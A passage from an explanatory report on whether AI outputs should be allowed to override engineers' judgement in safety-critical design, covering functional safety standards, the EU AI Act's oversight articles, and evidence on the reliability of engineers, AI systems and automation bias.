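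Even within its subject, the line is not an outright ban. Under IEC 61508-3, a company can use a technique marked "not recommended" if it explains why during safety planning and agrees the reasons with the assessor. The standard's overview of techniques also describes AI-based systems as a "very efficient" support for forecasting and correcting faults.

AI error rates are a bigger obstacle than the table. According to *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, AI models typically aim for 80–99% accuracy, and railways do not currently use AI for such functions because of the gap between that accuracy and the required hazard rates. Suppose an AI system judges once an hour whether a track is clear and is right 99% of the time. It makes an average of one error per hundred hours, or 10⁻² per hour, which is a million times the highest rate allowed at SIL 4 (10⁻⁸ per hour). This comparison overstates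 the problem a little, since some errors are harmless (the train stops even though the track is clear) and other safeguards may catch the rest. But those safeguards would have to close nearly all of a very large gap.

A record of safe operation would not close the gap quickly either. Braband and Schäbe put the record needed for SIL 4 at 3 × 10⁸ hours without a failure, which is about 34,000 years for one unit, or 34 years for a thousand units running day and night. The figure follows from a common statistical rule that after T hours with no failures, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/T. Braband and Schäbe propose instead to inspect the model itself and to allocate part of the system's budget for dangerous random failures to the AI.

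Letting a person override the AI can reduce the requirements it must meet under the standard. Braband and Schäbe suggest that an assistance system normally needs no safety integrity level (SIL) "if a human can always override the system". Yet *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) includes decision-support tools "where erroneous results may affect safety" among the systems to which IEC 61508 can apply. The AI that rated the cracked pressure vessel "fit" could match either description. On paper, the engineer can always reject its verdict, so it may need no SIL. But if she signs a hundred verdicts in a batch, an error reaches the vessel unchecked.

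Braband and Schäbe insist that a hazard and risk analysis must decide the matter in each case. A careful analyst would therefore look for evidence on whether engineers actually reject wrong verdicts, rather than rely on their job titles. The standard gives limited help with this. According to the scope in BSI's *BS EN IEC 61508-1 ED3*, the draft third edition of Part 1 accepts that a person can form part of a safety-related system but does not consider the related human-factors requirements in detail.

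### A report on AI, and the requirements meant to follow it

IEC 61508 was not written with modern AI in mind, so ISO and IEC issued a supplement, ISO/IEC TR 5469. It covers AI inside a safety function, ordinary safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and the "use of AI systems to design and develop safety related functions" (ISO/IEC, 2024). The last of these makes it one of the few documents in this field that deal directly with design work.

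TR 5469 has six usage levels. At levels A1 and A2, the AI is part of the safety-related system, and at A1 it can make decisions automatically. Levels B1 and B2 are for AI that engineers use only during development. At level C, the AI is outside the safety function but may affect it indirectly. At level D, the AI has no effect on the safety function because designers have separated the two sufficiently.

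*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) gives an example of level D. The AI predicts how leaking hydrogen will spread, to help operators understand the situation. A separate emergency shutdown system, built on conventional safety logic, does not depend on the prediction, so it should work even if the AI is wrong. One could still argue for level C if a reassuring prediction might keep an operator in the room longer, since the shutdown system protects the plant but not necessarily the operator.

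Levels B1 and B2 fit an engineer's design assistant best, but they differ in whether the function under development will make automated decisions once in service, not in whether the engineer can reject the assistant's proposals. An AI system that sizes a reactor's relief valve could therefore get the same usage level whether the engineer or the software makes the final decision.

The report also divides AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop Class I with existing functional safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, and for Class III no adequate set of methods is known. According to BSI, the draft third edition of IEC 61508-1 applies to Class I software, and to Class II software when used with a new specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. It makes no such provision for Class III. This limits AI, but the limit depends on whether anyone can assure the technology, not on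 who has authority over it.

TS 22440 is the planned successor to the report. Technical reports are "only informative", as Becker and colleagues explain, whereas the first part of TS 22440 is titled "Requirements", according to its ISO/IEC project record. TS 22440 is still unfinished, and the ISO/IEC committee vote on its third part, which contains examples, closed on 11 April 2026.

The third edition of IEC 61508 isn't in force yet either. IEC registered the final text of the software part for approval on 1 June 2026, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for the new edition. Until then, companies work to the existing software part (IEC, 2010), which has a single line on fault correction.

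None of these standards binds a company by itself. In the EU, a manufacturer that follows a "harmonised" standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements, but IEC 61508 does not have that status, as Becker and colleagues note. Companies follow it because customers, insurers and regulators expect them to, and German courts may count compliance in a manufacturer's favour when they assess liability. The standard also leaves much about AI open to argument. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), from the IET, a British engineering institution, found no generally agreed norms of good safety practice for AI and advised companies to use "alternative safety arguments" instead. So neither an engineer who disagrees with an AI output nor a manager who wants to follow it has a written norm to cite.

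### Nuclear regulators have set out principles

In September 2024 the nuclear regulators of Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States jointly published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. The paper sets out high-level principles, with particular emphasis on the consequences of an AI failure and how much autonomy the system has. It creates no new requirements. The regulators have no joint power to make rules, so each would have to adopt any binding rule separately.

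An older American rule is more useful to an engineer. Appendix B to Part 50 of the federal nuclear regulations requires licensees to have safety-related designs verified by "individuals or groups" other than the original designers. They may use a design review, an alternative calculation or a test programme. A qualified engineer could be the independent checker of a design drafted by an AI system. The wording fits badly if an AI system checks an engineer's design, because software is neither an individual nor a group. The system might still perform the alternative calculation for a human checker.

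This rule is binding and concerns design work, which is unusual among provisions in this field. But it dates from 1970, long before anyone faced this problem, and does not determine what happens when the checker and the designer disagree.

### The AI Act's power to disregard, override or stop

The EU AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, is binding law and includes an explicit right to override. Under Article 14, the provider of a high-risk AI system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to understand the system's limits and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to decide not to use the system in a particular situation, to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

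Article 26 also requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need.

Suppose the AI that rated the pressure vessel were high-risk and the plant had assigned its oversight to the engineer. Releasing the vessel without giving her a chance to object would be hard to reconcile with Article 14. A verdict that took effect after 48 hours unless she contested it might be acceptable if she had a real chance to reverse it. The batch of a hundred assessments is less clear. She had the authority to reject each one, but the plant gave her very little time to use it, and Article 26 requires support as well as authority.

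The articles would help her much less against the plant manager. Article 14 gives the overseer power over the AI system, but it does not cover a superior who has heard both recommendations and prefers the system's. The plant also chooses who oversees the system, and it could choose the manager if he had the competence and training. The engineer would then have no special standing under the Act.

The Act's record-keeping duties are similarly limited. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically. Under Articles 19 and 26, providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. The vessel's next inspection is two years away, so if the plant deleted the logs after six months, they would be gone for eighteen months before anyone could see whether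 the crack had grown. An "appropriate" period arguably lasts at least until the next inspection, but the Act initially leaves that judgement to the company. The logs would show what the system did and when, but they need not include the engineer's reasons for disagreeing.

Most of these duties do not apply directly to aviation, cars, railways or ships, whose product laws the Act lists in Section B of Annex I. For high-risk AI in such products, the European Commission must instead take the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 into account when it writes rules for the sector. Article 108 imposes this obligation for aviation, which is why EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as a response to those requirements.

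Only Section 2 of the Act can affect pilots and controllers in this way. It includes Article 12 on logging and Article 14 on oversight, but not Articles 19 and 26, which are in Section 3. An aircraft system might therefore have to record events and allow an override, but the Act itself would not require an airline to keep the logs for six months or appoint a competent overseer. EASA can set such requirements in its own rules, and it told Halldale that organisations would have to keep traceable records for oversight and investigations.

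The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, had come into force and delayed them until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as critical infrastructure, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

### Is an AI that helps size a bridge high-risk?

If an engineer asks an AI system to choose the depth and plate thickness of the steel girders for a road bridge, the system probably doesn't count as high-risk, even though hundreds of people could die if the girders were too weak.

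The product laws in Annex I make an AI system high-risk if it is a product they cover or a safety component of one, and if they require an independent body to assess that product. Annex I covers lifts, machinery, toys and pressure equipment, among other things, but it doesn't cover bridges or list the EU's regulation on construction products. The design assistant is also not a component of the bridge in any ordinary sense, because it stays on the engineer's computer.

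The other route to high-risk status is through Annex III, which lists specific uses. Its entry on critical infrastructure covers safety components in the "management and operation" of road traffic and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. An AI system that closes a bridge to lorries in high winds could well qualify, since it helps to operate the road. An AI system that sized the bridge's girders five years earlier might not, because it was used for design.

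Until a court reads the Act more broadly, an engineering firm would have good grounds to treat its sizing tool as outside the high-risk category. The Act defines a safety component as a component of a product or of an AI system, and a design calculation is neither. There is a case for a broader reading, because the definition also depends partly on whether a failure would endanger people's health and safety, and the failure of an undersized girder would. A court could stretch the wording after a disaster.

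The pressure vessel case is similar. Annex I lists the law on pressure equipment, but that law mainly covers new equipment placed on the market, and an AI system that rates a crack after ten years of service was never part of the vessel the manufacturer sold. Annex III might apply if the vessel belonged to a gas supply network and the AI's rating automatically kept it in operation. It probably would not apply in a chemical plant that makes paint. The engineer's right under the Act to override the AI would depend on what the vessel contains and whom it supplies, even if the crack and the danger to people nearby were the same.

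So for much design work, the engineer's authority depends on licensing law, building regulations and her contract rather than on the Act. The bridge engineer is at least likely to need a licence or an official approval, because bridges are public works.

### The regimes compared

| Regime | Whose authority it protects | Effect on AI | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA levels and concept papers | End user, up to Level 3A | Conditions that grow with the AI's authority | No, except through special conditions for one product |
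| EASA NPA 2025-07 | Mainly the end user | Would limit criticality and learning in service | Not yet, a proposal |
| FAA roadmap (2024) | Nobody's in particular; the company is accountable | Conditions, agreed project by project | No |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Nobody's in particular | Conditions for learned models in products | No, a draft industry standard |
| DO-330 | The engineer's, indirectly, since someone must check an unqualified tool | Conditions | Where an authority accepts it as the way to comply |
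| IEC 61508-3 (2010) | Nobody's in particular | Advises against AI for fault correction at SIL 2–4 | No, unless a contract or regulator requires it |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 and TS 22440 | Nobody's in particular | Conditions by usage level and technology class | No; the report is informative, the specification unfinished |
| ISO 26262 tool confidence | The engineer's, indirectly, as a reviewer | Conditions | Mostly through contracts and vehicle approval |
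| Nuclear regulators' paper (2024) | People generally | Principles | No |
| US nuclear design control (Appendix B) | An independent design checker's | No AI clause | Yes |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | The person assigned to oversee a high-risk system | Conditions | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 |

None of the clauses compared here expressly forbids an AI output from overriding a design engineer. Article 14 comes closest, but it protects the engineer only if the system is high-risk and her employer has assigned her to oversee it. The tool standards often require somebody to check an AI output, but they do not give that person's conclusion priority. EASA's second proposal, TS 22440 and the new edition of IEC 61508 could each change this by adding a rule for the design office. A company's own approved procedures may also be stricter than any of these texts.

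For now, the plant manager who restarts the vessel against the engineer's advice does not breach any of these clauses simply by preferring the AI output. If the vessel bursts, he and the company may still have broken ordinary workplace safety law, which would apply equally if he had relied on a handbook or a guess.

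## How reliable are engineers' judgements and AI outputs?

A plant manager who follows an AI output against an engineer's advice assumes the AI is more likely to be right. A rule that the engineer must always prevail rests on the opposite assumption. Researchers have tested engineers by asking them to predict something and then measuring it. They have tested AI systems for a much shorter time, mostly on problems with known answers. Neither body of evidence shows that engineers or AI systems are more reliable in general.

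### Engineers' predictions about soft ground

Soft clay is a good subject for testing engineers' judgement, because researchers can load it until it fails without endangering anyone. In *Reliability of Embankment Performance Predictions* (1976), Mary Ellen Hynes and Erik Vanmarcke reported on seven internationally known geotechnical engineers, who specialise in soil and foundations. Each engineer predicted how high a test embankment could go before the clay beneath it failed, and gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of including the true height. None of the seven ranges included it.

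If the ranges had been well judged and the engineers' errors independent, the chance of seven misses would have been 0.5⁷, or 1 in 128. This figure overstates the evidence of overconfidence, because all seven engineers were judging the same clay and probably used similar methods. One embankment also can't show how well these engineers judge in general. Still, the result suggests that they were too sure of themselves. A manager who cannot follow the technical argument may have little to judge by except how sure the engineer sounds.

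Gregory Baecher, a professor of civil engineering at the University of Maryland, tested himself in the same way. His lecture slides, in Texas A&M University's *27th Spencer J. Buchanan Lecture Booklet* (2021), plot 65 of his own probability judgements against what happened and show that he was overconfident too. He also uses the Hynes and Vanmarcke study to illustrate the wisdom of crowds, arguing that a group often forecasts better than any of its members.

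Averaging did not help much in a larger exercise at Ballina, in New South Wales. *Insights from a shallow foundation load-settlement prediction exercise* (Doherty, Gourvenec and Gaone, 2017) describes two almost identical concrete footings, each 1.8 metres square, which researchers loaded with concrete blocks until the clay gave way. The footings failed at 205 kilonewtons, about the weight of 21 tonnes. Beforehand, 88 people from 13 countries had submitted 50 predictions, 23 from practising engineers, 16 from academics and 11 from undergraduates. All had access to the same unusually thorough site data.

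The predicted failure loads for the footing ranged from 130 to 2,240 kilonewtons, with a median of 331 and an average of 404, which was nearly double the measured load. Only about a tenth of the predictions came within 20% of the measured load, and 82% were too high, which is the dangerous direction. Predictions of how far the footing would sink under a quarter of its failure load were even less accurate, ranging from 0.1 to 877 millimetres when it actually sank 3 millimetres. Practitioners' predictions were not clearly better than those of academics or students.

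The data were good enough to get the right answer. The most accurate entry used a textbook formula for the failure load,

Q = A(N_c s_u + q N_q),

where A is the area of the footing, s_u is the strength of the clay, q is the pressure of the soil beside the footing, and N_c and N_q are standard factors. The footing stood in a pit with a gap around it, so no soil pressed down beside it and the second term disappears. With N_c = 6 and a strength of 10 kilopascals, the formula gives 3.24 × 6 × 10 = 194 kilonewtons, which the entrant rounded up to 200. The least accurate entry, at 2,240, used the same formula.

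Most of the difference came from what people put into their calculations. One site test, in which a small vane twists in the clay, gave a strength of 14 kilopascals. An engineer who used this figure without the usual correction would predict about 270 kilonewtons. Overlooking the gap around the footing could add up to another 50% in a computer model, bringing the total to roughly 400 kilonewtons. These two mistakes, which a reviewer could easily miss, are enough to reach the average prediction. Doherty and colleagues found no clear relation between method and accuracy, and they attribute the spread to subjective choices about soil properties, boundary conditions and how to read the output.

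These engineers were volunteers, and nobody's life depended on their answers. In practice, a colleague would check the work, and the designer would traditionally divide the predicted failure load by a safety factor of about 3. If each entrant at Ballina had applied that factor, 47 of the 50 designs would have carried their load. The other three, based on predictions of 690, 1,750 and 2,239 kilonewtons, would have allowed more load than the clay could bear. The safety of ordinary foundations therefore depends a good deal on safety margins and checks, as well as on the judgement of the engineer who signs the design.

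### Predictions that engineers can correct as they go

The footings were a simple problem, and real roads on the same kind of ground have also surprised their designers. Kelly, in *Insights from the Ballina bypass prediction exercise*, recalls that many predictions of how far the bypass's embankments would settle proved inaccurate once construction began. The builders overcame the bad predictions, though at a cost, by using the observational method, in which engineers measure how the ground behaves during construction and change the work accordingly.

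To find out why the predictions had been poor, researchers built a trial embankment 3 metres high and invited outsiders to predict its behaviour. Most of the 28 predictions they received underestimated the settlement, and the entrants generally assumed water would pass through the clay about ten times more easily than it did.

Predictions can be both too high and too low on a single site. *Resolving major discrepancies between predicted and monitored settlements of a highway embankment* describes a 410-metre embankment for which the designers expected between 125 and 300 millimetres of settlement. Settlement exceeded the prediction by nearly 300% in some places and was less than 20% of the predicted amount in others, so an average over the whole length might have made the predictions look reasonable.

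Engineers' calculations are more accurate when they already know the answer, but not by as much as one might hope. In *General Report of Technical Session 3B*, Van and Barends reviewed conference papers in which nearly all the calculations were made after the measurements. They were satisfied if a calculation came within 10% to 50% of the measured result, and they noted that true advance predictions were rare.

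Results from geotechnical engineering may understate how reliable engineers are in general, because soil varies more than steel and nobody can see most of it. Siddique expects five experienced engineers to produce five different fault trees, which suggests that engineers in other fields disagree too, although differences between diagrams are harder to score than errors in a predicted failure load.

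Once the vessel restarts, the engineer who doubts it may get no measurement of the crack until the next shutdown, whereas the builders of the bypass could adjust as they watched the embankment settle. If she is badly wrong, the vessel may fail before that shutdown.

### Why fixed rules often beat experts

Psychologists have compared experts with simple formulas since the 1950s. In a "clinical" prediction, an expert considers the facts of a case and forms an opinion, while a "statistical" or "mechanical" prediction combines the facts using a fixed formula. Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty such comparisons in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), including predictions of whether a prisoner would reoffend or a student would do well. In all but one, the formula did at least as well as the expert.

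*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*, by William Grove and colleagues (2000), extended the comparison to 136 studies. Mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate than the experts' on average. They were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, while the experts were substantially better in only 6% to 16%. Mechanical prediction kept its advantage even over experienced experts. In a large share of the studies the two were about equally accurate, which also favors mechanical prediction if it is cheaper.

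A supporter of letting AI override engineers could reasonably cite this literature. Experts tend to be inconsistent, give too much weight to vivid details and rarely learn how their past predictions turned out. The Ballina entrants, as a group, were at least inconsistent. Doherty and colleagues draw a similar lesson and want software to turn site measurements directly into soil properties, so that fewer results depend on who makes the choice. One of them had already built such a program for piles under sideways loads. In principle, an engineer using it has to judge only whether the site data suit the task.

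Meehl himself made an exception for that remaining judgement. He imagined a formula that correctly predicts that a certain professor goes to the cinema on most Friday evenings. If the professor has just broken his leg, an observer who knows this should ignore the formula. The engineer's concern about frequent starts and stops could be a broken leg, an important fact that the AI system has not taken into account. But experts also see broken legs where there are none, and if they override a good formula every time a case feels special, the results will usually be worse.

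The results may not carry over to decisions about rare failures. A formula for predicting reoffending can draw on the records of thousands of prisoners, many of whom reoffended. Pressure vessels seldom burst, so even a long record may contain too few failures to identify the warning signs.

The recorded outcomes are also incomplete and misleading. If the engineer keeps the vessel shut down and the plant replaces it, nobody learns whether it would have held, so her false alarms are rarely discovered. If she lets a weak vessel restart and it survives two years by luck, her decision looks correct in the record. An AI system trained on those records would reproduce the same distortions.

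Scarce feedback also weakens the case for trusting the engineer's judgement. Daniel Kahneman, who distrusted expert intuition, and Gary Klein, who admired it, agreed in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that people develop reliable intuitions only where the environment is regular enough to be predictable and they have had enough chances to learn its regularities. Baecher's slides for Texas A&M University make a related point about weather forecasters, who get both repetition and feedback. An engineer who has assessed 400 cracks and never found out what happened to most of them has had repetition without much feedback.

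Engineering also adopted fixed rules long ago, through codes and standards that leave only unsettled cases to judgement. Meehl's comparison mostly concerned cases that a formula could handle, but an engineer and an AI system are most likely to disagree about cases that established formulas handle badly. A large study of ordinary cases could not show whether the engineer or the AI system is better at judging these.

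### The AI Engineer and its wind turbine foundation

The most ambitious recent evidence on AI outputs comes from *Closed-loop AI achieves certifiable engineering design*, which describes a system called The AI Engineer that designs the foundation of a 20-megawatt floating wind turbine. The system starts from a written account of what the owner wants, the sea conditions and the applicable rules. A language model converts this into a specification and selects which engineering program to run next. One program removes steel from lightly stressed parts of a rough shape and adds it where the stresses are high. The system then scales the layout up to 20 megawatts, and an optimiser adjusts diameters and wall thicknesses, while conventional software simulates the wind, waves and mooring lines.

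If a program crashes or a result breaks a limit, the system picks from a set of predefined corrections and tries again. At the end it produces drawings and a report, and an "Automated Reviewer" scores the design out of 100. The search stops only when the design scores at least 85 overall and at least 60 on each of five dimensions.

The AI design was compared with TuQiang, a 20-megawatt demonstration project that more than 200 researchers and engineers had developed over two years. The AI design needs 255.5 tonnes of steel per megawatt, 8.1% less than TuQiang's 278, which saves about 450 tonnes for the whole foundation. Its estimated capital cost is also 8.1% lower. The China Classification Society, which sets and applies technical rules for ships and offshore structures, then gave the design its Approval in Principle.

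This is a real achievement, but the comparison with a human design does not show how much the language model contributed. It coordinated the work, while conventional optimisers and solvers found the lighter structure. To separate the two contributions, an engineer would have to run the same optimisers on the same problem without the language model. The team also knew the rival design well, because TuQiang's chief scientist and the chief engineer of its foundation are among the co-authors.

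The approval is also limited evidence of the system's reliability. The team submitted one design, the highest-scoring of those it had generated. Even if only one in three of the system's designs deserved approval, it would have had a one in three chance of passing on its first attempt. The society's experts raised three rounds of questions, first on the design basis and stability, then on strength and fatigue, and finally on the moorings and extreme conditions. The team answered with further analyses and design revisions, so the certificate covers a design that human reviewers had helped to improve.

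Approval in Principle applies to a concept and doesn't replace approval of the detailed design, which remained a human task, as did planning the welds and their inspection. The simulations could not fully resolve breaking waves, and showing that the foundation would survive a typhoon would require physical tests. Some of the steel saving could disappear as engineers work out those details, though TuQiang's figure might also change.

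### Does the Automated Reviewer predict what regulators think?

The study makes a stronger claim about the Automated Reviewer than about the foundation. It calls the score of 85 a "faithful predictor of professional regulatory judgment", which would let the system screen thousands of designs without asking a regulator. If that were true, the reviewer could reasonably overrule an engineer's objection to a design, so the evidence for the claim should be examined closely.

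The team calibrated the reviewer on 11 real floating wind projects, then scored the same projects again using published classification rules. The Spearman rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.717, where 1 means they rank the projects identically and 0 means their rankings are unrelated. If the figure rests on 11 projects, the usual approximation gives a 95% range from about 0.2 to 0.9, so the match could be weak or close. Because the team did the second scoring itself, the correlation is evidence of rough agreement between two of its own scoring schemes, not between the reviewer and a regulator's decisions.

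The study also reports that the two scores agreed closely for 89% of the projects, but a reader cannot reproduce this percentage from the stated numbers. Ten projects out of 11 would be 91%, and nine would be 82%. The figure would fit eight projects out of nine, or 49 scores out of 55 if the team counted each project's five dimensions separately. The study may also have covered more projects than the published list includes, because it refers in some places to 11 projects and in others to "more than 11". The discrepancy does not prove that the reviewer is bad.

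The threshold of 85 is a strange predictor of approval, because roughly nine in ten of the reference projects that had passed regulatory review scored below it. It evidently favors unusually economical designs, since steel use and cost carry 55% of the weight and fatigue life only 15%. A design with the minimum 60 for fatigue and full marks elsewhere would score 94. The solvers enforce strength and fatigue limits separately, which is a much better safeguard than the score. To learn whether the reviewer catches unsafe designs, the team would have to test it on designs that regulators had rejected.

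### Language models on engineering problems

Most tests of language models use problems with known answers. SoM-1K (2025), a benchmark of about a thousand problems in the strength of materials, tested eight AI models, and the best answered 56.6% correctly. Many errors came from misreading diagrams, since language models given a written description of the diagram often did better than models given the diagram itself. An engineer who uploads a drawing and asks for the stress in a bracket should first check that the system has located the supports correctly.

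FEM-Bench (2025) tests models on writing programs for finite-element analysis, at about the level of a first graduate course. The best model at writing them, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, solved 30 of the 33 tasks at least once in five attempts but only 26 on all five, so its results were inconsistent on four tasks. An engineer who asks once and gets a plausible program can't tell from its fluency how reliably the model solves her task, but she can manage the inconsistency by running the program on a case with a known answer.

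AI companies have released much stronger models since then, so both sets of scores probably understate what current systems can do. But a model could answer every question in SoM-1K correctly and still choose the wrong inputs in practice, such as the uncorrected vane strength, because a textbook problem supplies the load, the supports and the strength of the material. At Ballina, people went wrong mainly in choosing those inputs, and the small planning model in the reliability study mentioned earlier had trouble with a similar kind of choice.

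### Why a second AI opinion may add little

Engineers who doubt one AI system's output can check it with a second system, but how much this helps depends on whether the two make different mistakes. Suppose each overlooks 10% of the hazards in a process. If their errors are independent, together they will overlook only 1%. If they always overlook the same hazards, together they will still overlook 10%, and the second system will make engineers more confident without finding anything the first missed.

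The evidence points towards the worse end of that range. Tan cites Kim and colleagues (2025), who found substantially correlated errors across more than 350 language models. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Tan also cites Goel and colleagues (2025), who found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Neither result is specific to engineering, but there is no obvious reason engineering would be an exception, since the models presumably learn it from many of the same textbooks and standards. Tan concludes that agreement among models counts as evidence only after someone has measured how well agreement predicts correctness on the task.

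Engineers also make the same mistakes as one another. At Ballina, 41 of the 50 predictions were too high, which is why their average was poor. A second engineer from the same firm, with the same training and preferred formula, may be only slightly more independent of the first than one language model is of another.

An engineer and an AI system can be useful to each other even if one is more accurate overall, provided that they draw on different information. If the handbooks are wrong about the vessel's steel, every system that learned from them will share the error. The engineer's own observation of cracks is valuable because it doesn't depend on the handbooks.

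### What decides who is more likely to be right

An AI system is most likely to be more reliable than an engineer when its data includes many similar cases, results come back quickly and somebody can check the answer. The same features help engineers learn, but software gains more from repetition because it can process far more cases than a person sees in a career. Its advantage shrinks when conditions differ from those in its data.

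| Decision | Similar past cases | When the result is known | Checking the answer | Fit with past data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stress in a steel floor beam | Very many | Within minutes | Easy, by a second calculation | Good |
| Settlement of an embankment | Many, but every site differs | Months or years | Possible during construction | Partial |
| Growth of a crack in a vessel | Many inspections, few failures | At the next shutdown | Only by inspecting again | Poor if the plant has changed how it operates |
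| Completeness of a hazard list | Few for a new design | Perhaps only after an accident | No complete check exists | Poor for a new design |

A conventional calculation can settle a disagreement between the engineer and the AI system about the floor beam, so it hardly matters which of them people trust more. For the hazard list, neither has a record that would justify much trust. Each can add hazards that the other missed, but a short combined list would not be evidence that the design is safe.

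Machine learning is particularly weak in unfamiliar conditions. According to the National Academies, it tends to reduce its overall error rate by doing better on common cases at the expense of rare ones. If the rare cases then become more common, the error rate rises. This is roughly the situation at the vessel's plant, which has a new pattern of starts and stops. A crack-rating system trained mainly on steady plants could perform poorly on plants like this despite an excellent overall record.

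The system also may not detect that a case is unlike its training data. The National Academies explain that a learned model represents only the features it needed for its training task, so it can miss a novelty in some other feature. One image classifier learned to tell bears from dogs partly by the snow in the background. If every plant in the training data ran steadily, the number of starts was no help in rating cracks, and the crack-rating system may have learned to ignore it. An engineer can miss a novelty too, but she can ask the operators what has changed since the last inspection.

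A good overall record does not establish who is right in a particular dispute. As a hypothetical example, if an AI system gives the right verdict on 95% of ordinary vessels and an engineer on 90%, and their errors are independent, then in 1,000 assessments only the engineer will be wrong 95 times and only the system 45 times. The system is therefore right in about two out of three disagreements. But if the vessels come from plants with an unfamiliar pattern of operation, the system's accuracy might fall to 60% and the engineer's to 85%. Only the engineer will then be wrong 90 times and only the system 340 times, so the engineer is right in nearly four out of five disagreements.

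The manager would therefore be reasonable to follow the system only if his vessel is in the first group. To know which group the vessel is in, he needs accuracy figures for plants that start and stop often, and a plant that changed its operation only recently is unlikely to have them.

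## Do people who may overrule an AI actually do so?

An engineer's right to overrule an AI system helps only if she overrules the system when it is wrong and accepts its answer when it is right. In experiments, people do neither reliably. They accept errors they could have caught and change correct answers, sometimes within the same task.

Automation bias leads to errors of omission and commission (Bertović, 2016, *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)*, a doctoral thesis on industrial inspection). People make an error of omission when they miss a problem because the automated aid did not point it out. For example, an AI system lists one crack in a pressure vessel, and the engineer therefore never looks for a second. People make an error of commission when they follow wrong advice, as when the system gives the depth of the known crack as 2 millimetres and the engineer copies that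 figure into her assessment, although the scan shows 5.

People also make the opposite mistake of rejecting advice that is better than their own judgement. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey called this "algorithm aversion" in a 2015 paper of that title. They asked participants to stake a bonus on either a statistical model's forecasts or a person's, usually their own. Participants who had watched the model forecast were less likely to choose it because they had seen it make mistakes, even though it had done better than the people. Bertović cites similar results from military research, in which 67–84% of participants underused a target-detection aid after seeing it fail.

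### Inspectors with a faulty aid

Bertović tested both faults in non-destructive testing, a task similar to the vessel's, in which inspectors look for flaws in a component without cutting it open. She gave 70 trainee inspectors images of welds containing 36 real defects, along with a report that supposedly came from automated software. She had written the report herself and planted seven errors in it: three missed defects, two wrong sizes and two false alarms. The trainees had to check the report against the images and correct it.

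All 68 trainees whose results she analysed accepted at least one of the seven errors, and on average they accepted 3.8. They still improved detection, from the report's 91% of the defects to 94%. The report had given the right size for 94% of the defects it found, but after the trainees' corrections the figure was 86%. About 71% of the trainees changed at least one correct measurement. Inspectors use a flaw's size to decide how serious it is, so a wrong correction could keep a cracked vessel in service.

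Screen recordings of 44 trainees help explain why they accepted the software's errors. The instructions required them to zoom in on every defect and measure it, but only 57% zoomed in on all of them and 39% measured all of them. Trainees who checked less accepted more of the missed defects. Bertović told half the group that the software was almost always correct and the other half that it was not always correct, but this made no measurable difference. The result is discouraging because Article 14 of the AI Act relies partly on overseers being aware of automation bias. Catching an error themselves seems to have worked better than a warning. Trainees who caught their first error early accepted an average of 2.9 of the seven errors, compared with 4.1 for those who caught it later.

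The experiment had no group working without the report, so it can't show how many of these errors the aid caused. The trainees had only half an hour's practice, and some of their bad measurements may come from misunderstanding the sizing rule.

Older studies that Bertović reviews did compare people working with and without an aid. In a flight simulation by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), non-pilots detected 97% of the events without an aid and 59% with an aid that failed to report them. Alberdi and colleagues (2004) gave experienced film readers 60 mammograms, half of them showing a cancer. When the computer aid failed to mark a cancer, readers using the aid found that cancer less often than readers without it.

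Professionals may do better than these figures suggest. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Those four all tested experts on tasks from their own work, and the studies that did find the bias under those conditions found it to be much weaker. Many of the other studies used paid online workers, who judged matters they knew and cared little about.

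Even experienced professionals can be misled by wrong AI suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced group rated 82% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. The least experienced group's accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

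### Are people with AI better than either alone?

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024). On average, people with an AI system did better than people alone, but worse than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better. This shortfall was small, at 0.23 standard deviations. If people could tell when the AI was wrong, they would have followed it only when it was right, and there would have been no shortfall.

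Combining people with AI tended to improve performance when the people were better than the AI, and to reduce it when the AI was better. Combinations also lost performance in tasks that required a decision and did better in tasks that required people to create something, so AI may help engineers draft a report but not judge a crack. A plant that compared assisted engineers only with unassisted ones would see an improvement and could easily miss that the assisted engineers did worse than the AI alone.

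The experiments in that review date from 2020 to mid-2023, mostly before people worked with conversational AI. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) tested people who could use a chatbot. It defines "cognitive surrender" as adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, as distinct from delegating part of a task and checking the result. Participants answered seven short reasoning questions, each with a tempting wrong answer. Some could consult GPT-4o, which the researchers had secretly instructed to answer some questions correctly and give the tempting wrong answer to others.

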